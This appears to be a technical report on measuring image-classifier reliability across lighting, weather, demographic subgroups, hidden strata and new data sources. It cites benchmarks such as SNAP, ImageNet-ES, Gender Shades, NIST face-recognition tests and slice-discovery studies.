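Averaged over all exposures, the volunteers were right 66% of the time. Four of the 13 models matched or beat that, led by Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B at 77%. On well-exposed photographs, however, the volunteers peaked at 89% and the best model at 80%. The volunteers also beat nearly every model on over-exposed pictures. Their average was low because their accuracy fell to chance on pictures more than three stops too dark, which looked black to them.

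The brief viewing was meant to limit people to one quick pass through the image, which is how most of the networks work. But counting five overlapping bottles in a fifth of a second is difficult, and with more time people would probably have scored above 89%. The models' true shortfall on good photographs may therefore be larger than 9 points.

The dark pictures put people at a different disadvantage, because a network receives the exact number for each pixel and can use the difference between 0 and 3, while both look black on a monitor. Someone who could turn up the brightness might have recovered much of the picture. The experiment also didn't test how well people see in a dim room, where their eyes adapt and most can find a cup at 10 lux. It does show that people shouldn't label a dark test image by looking at it. The label should come from a well-lit photograph of the same scene.

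Park and colleagues found a similar reversal with open-ended questions about rooms. On well-lit images, people scored 85.1% and GPT-4o scored 75.0%. When the images were four stops darker, people scored 74.2% and GPT-4o 72.4%, and at 7.5 stops darker, people scored 50.7% and GPT-4o 66.8%. GPT-4o may have guessed some of its correct answers on the dark images. In the researchers' separate multiple-choice test, GPT-4 without any image did better than some vision-language models that were given the darkest images.

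### Why one light level can hide different error rates

Many combinations of camera settings give the same exposure, so the SNAP collection contains sets of photographs that look almost identical. Kotseruba and Tsotsos checked whether models gave consistent answers within each set. They counted a set as inconsistent if the standard deviation of the results was larger than their mean. If a share p of the answers is right and the rest are wrong, the standard deviation divided by the mean is

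√((1 − p) / p),

which is above 1 only when p is below one half. A classifier that is right on 80% of a set therefore passes as consistent. Even by this lenient measure, the five best classifiers were inconsistent on nearly 10% of the sets, and some others on more than 20%.

A cell such as "10 lux, correctly exposed" therefore mixes pictures taken with different camera settings. Its error rate is an average over the settings in the test, and it holds only while the camera keeps using them in the same proportions. If a software update makes the camera use a high ISO more often in place of a long exposure, the error rate can change even though the light and the brightness of the pictures stay the same. Camera settings are a hidden property of the cell, as street lighting was in the earlier example.

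Baek and colleagues had already shown how much settings can matter. In 2024 they displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen and photographed them with the room lights on and off. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs. The table gives the accuracy of four of the models they tested.

| Model | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Average of 27 manual settings | Best manual setting |
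|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

EfficientNet-B0 with the best camera setting was more accurate than OpenCLIP-h with automatic exposure, although OpenCLIP-h has about 120 times as many weights. Baek and colleagues picked the best setting after seeing the results, which slightly inflates its accuracy, but each setting had a thousand pictures, so luck explains little of a gap this large. Some of the best settings produced pictures so pale that people had trouble making out the subject. A team with a weak cell should therefore try other camera settings before switching to a larger model.

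The very low scores for automatic exposure probably don't apply to ordinary scenes. In the SNAP photographs, classifiers did best near the automatic setting, whereas in ImageNet-ES most models did worse on automatic than on the average manual setting. The ImageNet-ES camera was photographing a glowing screen, which in a dark room may have caused its light meter to misjudge the exposure. The screen also limits what the experiment can show about darkness, because it makes its own light and stays almost as bright with the lamps off. Switching off the lamps changed accuracy by only 2.4 to 4.4 points under automatic exposure, though by up to 18.2 points at some fixed settings.

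*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced a successor, ImageNet-ES Diverse, with 192,000 photographs of objects that don't emit light. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes the objects as printed pictures photographed under six kinds of lighting.

To map reliability, the tester should use the same camera and automatic mode that the finished system will use. The tester should also save the ISO and exposure time of every test picture, in case either setting needs its own axis on the map.

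### Fog, snow and rain by degrees

Bad weather also hides a scene gradually, but testers can't control how thick real fog is. For *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) generated the weather with a diffusion model, a program that makes pictures from a text description. They trained a small add-on to the model for each combination of object and condition, such as a category of object in heavy snow. Increasing the add-on's weight puts more snow into a picture while the object stays much the same. The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet categories and 14 conditions, including fog, snow, rain, dust and several artistic styles. An automatic filter removed pictures that no longer showed the right object, and a human check found that about 1% of the remaining pictures were still wrong.

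The final set has 192,168 pictures at six levels, from no change to the most severe. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and recorded the failure point for each picture, the lowest level at which the classifier gave a wrong answer. Failures built up gradually in snow, but most failures in a cartoon style came at about the same level, perhaps because classifiers began to answer "comic book".

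The classifiers' ranking could also change with severity. On images in a painting style, one standard network was more accurate than the others at low severity and less accurate at high severity. Someone choosing between two classifiers needs to know their accuracy at the severity expected in use, because a single average could favour the wrong one.

To check the generated weather against real photographs, Dünkel and colleagues trained a classifier on OOD-CV, a collection that includes real examples of fog, rain and snow. Its accuracy on generated pictures stayed near 95% up to a level of 1.5 and then fell, most of all in fog, but remained higher than on the real bad-weather photographs. The researchers suspect that the real photographs were also noisier and of lower quality. If so, the generated pictures are better for measuring the effect of fog alone, but a tester who used them to predict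 errors in real fog would still expect too few.

The levels also have no physical unit. A fog level of 2.0 doesn't correspond to any known visibility in metres, so a tester would have to match the levels to photographs taken on days with measured visibility before entering the result in a cell. The 14 conditions don't include darkness either.

### Whether darkened pictures can stand in for night

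The simplest way to imitate darkness is to reduce the brightness of a daytime picture. Stored pixel values aren't proportional to light, so Park and colleagues first scale each value to between 0 and 1 and raise it to the power 2.2. They then halve the result for every stop of darkness and convert it back. After nine stops, pure white has dropped from 255 to about 15, so the whole picture uses only the values from 0 to about 15.

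Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See through Illumination Extremes with Event Streaming*, varied the brightness of pictures in 17 steps, from a twentieth to 20 times the original. Their main results are averages over all 17 steps, so they don't show where accuracy starts to fall.

Real photographs taken in poor light contain sensor noise, which reducing a picture's brightness doesn't reproduce. Park and colleagues made two versions of each dark picture, one with simulated noise and one without, and accuracy fell further on the noisy version. They also compared both methods with real pairs of indoor photographs taken in good and poor light. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the real noise, the measure used earlier to compare test data with real use, was 14.8 for pictures that were only darkened and 3.3 for those with simulated noise. Pictures with simulated noise are therefore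 closer to real ones, at least for the one indoor camera tested, but a model may still make a different number of errors on the two.

A test that darkens pictures may also be harsher than real use if it doesn't imitate how a camera corrects for low light. In a dark room, a real camera raises its ISO or lengthens its exposure, so it rarely produces a picture nine stops too dark.

Baek and colleagues found more direct evidence that digital tests can mislead. They retrained ResNet-50 with several kinds of altered pictures. Adding heavy digital alterations to a milder set raised accuracy on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of digitally corrupted pictures, from 51.7% to 57.4%, but lowered it on their real photographs from 50.4% to 49.1%. A developer who looked only at ImageNet-C would have chosen the version that did slightly worse on real photographs. Replacing half of the training pictures with photographs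 taken at varied settings raised accuracy on the real photographs from 49.6% to 55.8%. Some of that gain may be specific to the studio where both the training and test photographs were taken.

Generative models can add the headlights and shadows that simple darkening leaves out. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) used six programs to turn 40 daytime driving pictures into night scenes and had three AI models judge the results. The judges accepted every real night photograph and 95.8% of the pictures from each of the two best generative models, but only 12.5% and 15.8% of those from two standard image-editing libraries.

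Across night, fog, rain and snow, most of the rejected pictures from two of the generative models looked realistic, but the models had changed the content of the scene, which can make the label wrong. Ruck and colleagues measured only how the pictures looked, so we can't tell from their results whether a classifier would make the same errors on a realistic generated night picture as on a real night photograph.

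The error rates in the map should therefore still come from real photographs, and suitable collections are starting to appear. *3L-D* (2026) contains real low-light images of scale-model forests, deserts, towns and countryside, taken at five standard night levels, each set with a reference frame. Programs that brighten dark pictures did worse on these images as the night levels got darker. A tester could run a classifier on the same images to measure its errors at each level.

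### Multimodal models in recent low-light tests

Several tests from late 2025 and 2026 cover vision-language (multimodal) models. In Park and colleagues' multiple-choice test, every model lost accuracy as the pictures got darker. At the darkest levels, some scored between 30% and 35%, close to the 33% expected from random guessing.

At the darkest level, when one open model, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, was asked whether objects were present, it missed 89% of those that were but reported only 5% of those that were not. A map for a robot that must not hit people should therefore list misses and false alarms separately. The model also answered "black" to 88% of the questions about colour, though black was the right answer to 15%. Brightening the models' input pictures with software helped at the two darkest levels but lowered accuracy at the three milder ones. An operator should use such software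 only in the cells where it helps.

*RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 multimodal models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1, on scenes a robot might meet. GPT-5.5 answered 41.8% of questions correctly when the picture was too dark overall and 54.4% when it was too bright. Gemini 3.1 scored 44.3% and 45.6%. Eight models did worse on the dark pictures and eight on the bright ones, so multimodal models in general don't share the classifiers' greater weakness on under-exposed pictures.

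However, the dark and bright pictures came with different questions, and there are no scores for GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 on normally lit versions, so the low scores could be due partly to hard questions. The researchers did compare some open models on the same questions before and after editing the pictures. The Qwen3.6 models dropped from 64.3% to 40.1%, but the edits included reflections, odd viewpoints and clutter as well as bad lighting.

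Yee and colleagues asked models whether a person was visible in computer-rendered scenes, at three distances and four times of day, including midnight. Averaged over the times of day, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 82.7% at 5.4 metres to 69.6% at 23 metres, and that of YOLO11x, a widely used detector, fell from 73.9% to 50.3%. Gemma-3-4b, a small open model from Google, scored 94.7% at the shortest distance, but almost all of those pictures showed a person. On a measure that gives equal weight to pictures with and without a person, it scored 50 out of 100, about the same as a program that always answered "yes".

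Their night labels also depend on whether people could make out the person in the picture. This is a fair way to compare models with human sight, but labels for a safety map have to record who was there, because a robot can hit someone who is invisible in its picture.

*NightIQA* (2026) tested 22 models on 1,078 questions about night photographs. Most general models were best at describing the scene and worst at identifying technical faults in the picture. A light sensor and the camera's record of its settings are therefore a better first choice than such a model for sorting pictures by noise or blur.

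Poor light thus still lowers the accuracy of multimodal models, but these tests don't establish by how much for the newest commercial ones. GPT-4o is the most recent large commercial model scored in these tests on the same questions in good and poor light, and OpenAI has released several generations of models since.

A user can measure the drop for a newer model by photographing the same scenes in both kinds of light. Suppose a model is right on 85% of 500 scenes in good light and 77% in poor light. On 60 scenes it is right only in good light, and on 20 only in poor light. The drop is (60 − 20)/500 = 8 points, with a standard error of

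√(60 + 20 − 40²/500) / 500 ≈ 1.75 points,

so the 95% interval runs from 4.6 to 11.4 points. With 500 different scenes for each kind of light, the same accuracies would give a wider interval, from 3.2 to 12.8 points.

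## Measuring error rates across subgroups, including unlabelled ones

Someone has to label traits of the person in the picture, such as age, skin colour or the stage of a disease, before a tester can compare error rates across them. Much of the best evidence comes from face analysis, because researchers and independent laboratories have tested it on large collections of labelled faces.

### Why testers cross two attributes

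In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that labelled a face as male or female. They found that 80% and 86% of the people in two existing test sets had lighter skin, so they built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the countries' populations are near opposite ends of the range of human skin colour.

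A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They used skin type rather than race because people of the same race can have very different skin types, and because racial categories vary between countries. The table gives the share of faces that each program misclassified.

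| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker skin | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

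These error rates are out of date, because the programs date from 2017 and the companies have since retrained them. They still show what a chart that splits results by one attribute at a time can hide. In the separate rows for sex and skin colour, IBM's program failed on about a fifth of women and about a fifth of darker-skinned people, but it failed on more than a third of darker-skinned women.

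Error rates grouped by a single attribute can also suggest a problem where there is none. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people, but nearly all of those errors were on women. It was as accurate on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men.

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have caused part of the gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and people's skin colour varied most. Microsoft's program misclassified 24% of the 154 darker-skinned women there and nobody else. There were only about 27 lighter-skinned women, but even a 12% error rate among them would have been half the rate for darker-skinned women. Differences between the countries' photographs therefore don't fully explain the result. Skin colour may not be the direct cause either. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest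 that it may correlate with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

### One threshold and two kinds of error

A system that searches for a face can miss the right person or return the wrong one. British police use such a system to identify people in pictures from security cameras, phones and doorbells. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they make around 25,000 searches a month in a database of about 19 million photographs taken in custody. The system scores each stored photograph for its similarity to the picture and reports a match when the score is above a threshold.

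*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of this algorithm by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets and reported their own ethnicity. It used their photographs to search a database of about 180,000 photographs, nearly all real custody pictures, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. The database contained another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches and none in 3,914.

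Without a threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold the program also returns candidates when the person is absent, and all of them are wrong. The next table shows the results at four of the report's five thresholds. A true match means the right person was among the top two candidates and scored above the threshold. A false match means the person was absent but at least one candidate scored above it.

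| Group | True matches at 0.9 | True matches at 0.8 | False matches at 0.9 | False matches at 0.85 | False matches at 0.8 | False matches at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 91.9% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 32.6% |
| Asian | 97.9% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 43.7% |
| Black | 86.9% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 51.0% |
| White | 91.3% | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.04% | 11.6% |
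| Black women | 90.1% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| White women | 92.1% | 98.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 90.5% | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false matches in any group, but the program missed 13.1% of Black people and only 2.1% of Asian people. At 0.8 it missed between 0.6% and 1.3% of each ethnic group, but the false matches were very unequal. Which kind of error is unequal therefore depends on the threshold. A reader would think the system's main weakness was missing Black men if they saw only the first column, or confusing Black women with one another if they saw only the false matches at 0.8.

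The 9.9% for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%. The standard error is roughly twice what the same number of independent searches would give, probably because each of the 60 women appears in about ten photographs. The 0.04% for white people represents about one false match in some 1,600 searches. Black women clearly had more false matches than white people, but the ratio of the two figures, about 250, is too uncertain to quote as a measurement.

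The difference in true matches between Black and white people at 0.9 is less secure. Its p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large if the two groups were the same, is 0.033. The laboratory counts this as significant because it is below 0.05. A Bonferroni correction for the three pairs of ethnic groups would lower the limit to 0.017. The gaps between Asian people and each of the other two groups would still be significant, but the gap between Black and white people would not.

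Crossing more attributes would soon leave too few volunteers in each subgroup for a precise estimate. If the laboratory had divided the 60 Black women equally into three age bands, each band would have had 20 women and a standard error of about 4.5 points.

According to the Home Office, the setting police use finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In this table, that setting corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where false match rates differ between groups. Trained staff check every candidate. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that it says can run at settings with no significant difference between groups, and has asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the system.

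One remedy, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends, is to set the threshold for the group with the most false matches. In the British test, the lowest threshold that keeps false matches at or below 2% in every group is 0.85, which reduces true matches overall from 99.0% to 97.4%. A separate threshold for each group might lose fewer true matches, but NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) points out that a search system usually cannot adjust to the person in the picture.

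All of these results come from good photographs, in which the volunteers' faces were in focus with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Doorbell cameras often produce much worse images. The laboratory warns that scores change with image quality and that the threshold may need adjusting. Its table can fill in a performance map for clear pictures, but not for blurred or dark ones.

### Who is searched for and who is in the database

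The false-match rate also depends on how many photographs the program has to reject. If two different people from the same group match by mistake with probability f, and the database has n photographs of that group, the chance of at least one false match in a search is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

NIST gives an invented example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The system falsely matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons, and two different men once in 10 million. A search for a woman who isn't in the database then returns a false match about 18% of the time, and a search for a man who isn't in it does so 0.8% of the time, although the database has four times as many men.

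By the same formula, a tolerable false-match rate can rise quickly as the database grows. The British test database had about 30,000 photographs of Black women, and 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in it gave a false match at a threshold of 0.8. With ten times as many photographs, the rate would be 1 − 0.901¹⁰, or about 65%. The formula assumes that the program compares the picture with each stored photograph separately. Some search programs work differently, and NIST says that testers must measure those directly. In either case, the database's size and make-up belong on the map next to the threshold.

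The National Physical Laboratory then examined whose photographs come up by mistake, since the police might wrongly investigate these people. For searches without a true match, it applied a threshold of 0.7 and recorded the group of the top candidate. It used equal numbers of searches from each group, then reweighted the results to match the census and the arrest figures for England and Wales.

| Who is searched for | Searches that return anyone | Black women's share of top candidates | Black men's share | Asian men's share | White men's share |
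|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers from each group | 34% | 37% | 12% | 19% | 4% |
| Census proportions | 15% | 15% | 5% | 15% | 16% |
| Arrest proportions | 13% | 9% | 16% | 27% | 29% |

This is the formula for overall accuracy from the first section, with a new operational profile for each row. White men account for 69% of the arrests and Black women for 1%, so the reweighting greatly reduces the number of searches in which the algorithm does worst. The laboratory concludes that the choice of whom to search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does.

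That conclusion depends on the threshold. At 0.7 every group has many false matches, so the number of searches matters a lot. If we apply the arrest proportions to the group rates at 0.8 instead, searches for Asian men produce about 70% of the false matches and searches for white men almost none. This estimate is rough, because the test included only 45 Asian men, and the true rate for white men could be slightly above the zero measured among 86 of them. Still, at the stricter threshold the differences between groups outweigh the much larger number of white men searched for.

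Arrest figures also depend partly on whom the police choose to stop. The figures help predict where errors will occur, but a system that matches them is not necessarily fair.

### Face recognition results up to September 2026

In 2019 NIST reported that most of the face recognition algorithms it had tested had different error rates for different groups, and it has kept testing since. In its one-to-one test, an algorithm decides whether two photographs show the same person. *FRTE Demographics* describes how NIST compares groups. For each algorithm, NIST sets a single threshold that gives 3 false matches in 100,000 comparisons overall on high-quality portraits. It then measures the false match rate separately for every combination of five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. It compares only people of the same region, age group and sex, because they are the most likely to look alike.

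Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reports that the best algorithms in NIST's 1 September 2026 results have an error rate of 0.20% on police mugshots and 0.06% on visa photographs. Differences between groups persist despite this accuracy. People born in West Africa had the worst results of any region with 97.3% of the algorithms, women had worse results than men with 98.8%, and people aged 65 or over had the worst results of any age group with 98.2%.

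NIST measures how much an algorithm's false match rate varies across groups with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every group has the same rate and approaches 1 if one group has nearly all the false matches. In September, the median across algorithms was 0.62 and the lowest was 0.25. A coefficient of 0.62 would result if nine out of ten groups had the same rate and the tenth had a rate roughly 20 times as high.

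Accuracy and equality don't always improve together, so a buyer needs to check both. Innovatrics' new version tied for first place on mugshots and had a coefficient of 0.55, better than the median. SenseTime's new version moved up in three categories but had a coefficient of 0.73.

A coefficient also doesn't show how high the error rate is in the worst subgroup. The 2025 NIST slides show that an earlier Innovatrics algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, and about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. These were good portraits, so better cameras would not have removed the difference.

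Poor photographs mostly cause face recognition programs to miss true matches. NIST gives the example of a person with dark skin photographed in too little light. A reliability map for such a program should therefore show error rates for each combination of skin colour and lighting.

The difference in error rates between males and females can depend on age. *Face Recognition*, a talk by Grother (2026), gave results for people photographed twice, ten years apart. Men were generally easier to recognise than women, but among people first photographed in their early teens, one algorithm from 2024 missed 22.3% of males and 15.5% of females.

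The British test found few false matches among people over 41, which seems to contradict NIST's finding on old age, but the two tests measured different things. NIST compares old people only with other old people, whereas the British program searched a custody database in which three-quarters of the people were 40 or younger, so an older person had fewer chances of a false match. Also, few people in the British over-41 group can have been over 65.

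NIST has no record of people's ethnicity and uses their country of birth instead. For its search test, it chose countries with little recent migration from other continents and left out places such as France, Britain and the United States. Its figures are good evidence that an algorithm's error rates differ between groups, but a British or American operator can't use them as the error rates for groups in the local population.

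False matches can do serious harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition as of March 2026.

### Equal scores and unequal diagnoses

Medical classifiers have the same problem with thresholds. A program that reads chest X-rays gives each image a score for a disease, and the hospital chooses the score at which it acts. Researchers often summarize the program's performance by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

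A classifier can have the same AUC for two groups and still diagnose them very differently. Suppose it scores every patient in one group 0.1 lower than a similar patient in the other. The order of the patients within each group is unchanged, so the AUC is too, but if the same threshold is used for both groups, the classifier misses a larger share of the ill patients in the lower-scoring group.

In *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) found such shifts when they changed the brightness, contrast and sharpness of chest X-rays and compared results by race and sex. The AUC hardly changed in most cases, but at a fixed threshold, the share of ill patients that the program found and the share of healthy patients that it flagged rose or fell together, by different amounts in different groups. The same could happen when a hospital replaces its scanner,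 even if the AUC stays the same.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models that learn from X-rays and their accompanying reports, using five collections of chest X-rays from around the world. The models were more likely than radiologists to judge ill patients from disadvantaged groups to be healthy, and the rate was even higher for combined groups such as Black women. Reporting error rates separately by race and by sex would therefore have understated the problem, as it would have for the commercial programs of 2017.

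### Subgroups that nobody labelled

All these tests relied on records of sex, age, skin colour or place of birth, but often the subgroup that matters has no label. Medical researchers call this hidden stratification. A category such as "collapsed lung" contains several kinds of case, the classifier does badly on one of them, and the test data don't record which kind each case is.

Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues gave a well-known example in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020). A classifier for collapsed lungs had an overall AUC of 0.87, but many of the test patients already had a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for these patients, whose doctors had already found the problem, and 0.77 for patients without a drain, who most needed a diagnosis.

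The researchers describe three ways to look for such groups. An expert can list the likely subgroups in advance and label the test images accordingly. This gives the most reliable error rates, but it takes a lot of work and finds only the subgroups the expert thought of. The expert can also look for what the classifier's errors have in common. Finally, a program can search for groups of similar images with many errors, a method other researchers call slice discovery.

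### How slice discovery works

A slice is a set of images with something in common. Most slice discovery methods follow these steps:

1. The tester runs the classifier on labelled images that it did not see in training and records which answers are wrong.
2. A neural network turns each image into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Similar images get similar lists. The network can be the classifier itself or a separate one such as CLIP, so the tester doesn't need access to the classifier's internals.
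3. A clustering program groups images with similar embeddings. Some methods also give it the labels and the classifier's answers, which makes it more likely to separate errors from correct answers.
4. The program ranks the clusters by error rate and shows examples from the worst ones.
5. A person looks at the examples and proposes a description, such as "people under umbrellas".
6. The tester collects new images that fit the description and measures the error rate on them.

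The last step matters because the worst cluster, like the worst of many cells on a map, usually looks worse than it is. Even if the classifier's errors were completely random, a program that used them to form clusters could find a small group with an error rate of 50%.

Suppose a person detector is wrong on 8% of 2,000 images, and the worst cluster has 20 errors in 50 images, or 40%. Most of the 50 show people under umbrellas. The tester photographs 200 new people with umbrellas and finds 30 errors, or 15%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 21%. The detector does worse on people with umbrellas than it does overall, but their error rate is less than half what the cluster suggested. The tester can now add umbrellas as an axis of the map and use the new images for its first trustworthy error rate.

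Researchers can measure how often these methods succeed by planting subgroups where a classifier performs poorly and checking whether the methods find them. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) did this in *Domino*, using 1,235 planted subgroups in photographs, medical images and other medical recordings. Their method correctly identified 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. A search that found nothing was therefore weak evidence that a classifier had no hidden subgroup of this kind.

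The description in step 5 can also be wrong. A cluster that seems to be about umbrellas may be about rainy streets, and a tester who photographs umbrellas in the sun will miss the failure. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues showed 15 people 40 slices from two methods and asked them where an object detector did badly. The slices helped somewhat compared with a simple baseline, but the participants struggled to turn groups of pictures into correct explanations. A tester can guard against this by writing down two or three possible descriptions and collecting new images for each.

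These results suggest using slice discovery to propose new axes and fresh images to decide which to keep. The method also can't find a subgroup that is missing from the test data. For example, it can't find a cluster of wheelchair users if no test image shows a person in a wheelchair.

### Worst-group accuracy

Once a tester has a list of groups, a simple way to compare classifiers is by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where a model does worst:

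worst-group accuracy = min a(g),

where a(g) is the accuracy on group g. If a classifier is right on 98%, 95% and 60% of three groups, its worst-group accuracy is 60%, however rare the third group is. Unlike overall accuracy, this number stays the same if the operational profile changes, provided that the accuracy within each group does too.

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the largest comparison of this kind, covering over 10,000 models trained with 20 methods on 12 sets of photographs, medical images and text. In one set, Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most training pictures show the bird in front of its usual background, and the smallest of the four combinations of bird and background has only 56 of the 4,795 images. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 69.1%, and the best method raised it to 89.0%.

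However, averaged over all 12 sets, the best method reached only 66.2%, compared with 59.9% for ordinary training. Special methods helped when a background or similar cue was misleading, or when one category was rare. They helped little when a type of image was uncommon in training, and not at all when it was absent.

Yang and colleagues also tested ways for a developer without group labels to choose between versions of a model during training. On six of the sets, choosing the version with the best overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below that of the best possible choice. When the version was chosen by its accuracy on its worst category, such as "ill" or "healthy", the gap was only 1.8 points. This check needs no extra labels, because every labelled test set already records the categories. It works less well if the weak group is spread evenly over the categories, because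 then no category stands out.

Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's positive reports that are correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are ill, and take the ill and the healthy as the two groups. A model with 90% accuracy in each group would correctly report 45 patients as ill but would also report 95 healthy patients as ill, so only about 32% of its positive reports would be correct.

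| Model | Ill patients found | Healthy patients flagged | Worst-group accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 60% | 61% |
| B | 40 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 80% | 30% |

Model B has higher worst-group accuracy, but 70% of its alarms are false. Whether that is acceptable depends on what follows an alarm. Giving people a second scan may be worthwhile if it means finding ten more who are ill, while a false match in a police search can lead to an arrest. Worst-group accuracy therefore can't replace separate figures for misses and false alarms.

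The measure also depends on which groups the developer tests. Adding a group can only lower the figure or leave it unchanged, so a developer who tests fewer groups may report a better figure.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), by the same four researchers and the radiologist Judy Gichoya, tested whether chest X-ray classifiers and other medical models that had been corrected to treat groups more equally stayed fair on data from new hospitals. The corrections worked on data from the original source, but the models that were fairest there were often not the fairest on data from elsewhere. A hospital that buys such a model has to measure its error rates for each group again on its own patients.

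## Measuring accuracy on images from new places and sources

When a hospital buys a classifier trained on other hospitals' scans, its equipment, patients and staff habits may all differ from those in the training data. Nobody can list every difference, let alone plot each one on its own axis of a performance map. Researchers therefore also measure a classifier's overall accuracy on images from a new source, such as another hospital, another camera site or a second batch of photographs from the same website.

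### Remade test sets and new sites

The mildest test of this kind recreates an old test set by repeating the process that produced it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs from Flickr, which had supplied original images, and used only those uploaded in a similar period. They gave paid annotators the original instructions and kept 10,000 pictures. Every classifier did worse on the new set, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the accuracy of the best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance could explain about one point of the drop in a sample of this size.

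The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. If developers' years of tuning on the old test had fitted the models to its particular pictures, the newest models should have lost the most.

Much of the drop came from how the researchers chose the pictures. They tried to make the new set as easy as the old one by matching the two on the share of annotators who accepted each picture's label. Only about ten people had judged each picture, so some poor pictures scored well by luck, and the unfiltered Flickr pool probably contained more poor pictures than ImageNet did. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed each picture to 40 people, who accepted the label 85.2% of the time for the original set and 80.7% for the new one. After correcting for this bias, they found that only 3.6 ±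 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

The way a tester filters pictures is part of the source. Recht and colleagues brought accuracy back almost to its original level by using only the easiest new pictures. A tester who photographs a new site and throws out the unclear pictures will likewise measure a higher accuracy than users will get.

ObjectNet makes a larger change by showing objects from unusual angles and in varied scenes. Of its 313 categories, 113 are also in ImageNet. Taori, Dave and colleagues included it in a comparison of 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They note that a critic found possible problems with ObjectNet's labels but still found a substantial drop in accuracy after allowing for them.

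Other tests come from practical uses. In one wildlife test, the test images come from automatic cameras at places missing from the training data, where the angles, lighting and backgrounds differ. A satellite test uses images from 2002 to 2013 for training and images from 2016 to 2018 for testing, and scores each model by its accuracy in the region where it does worst.

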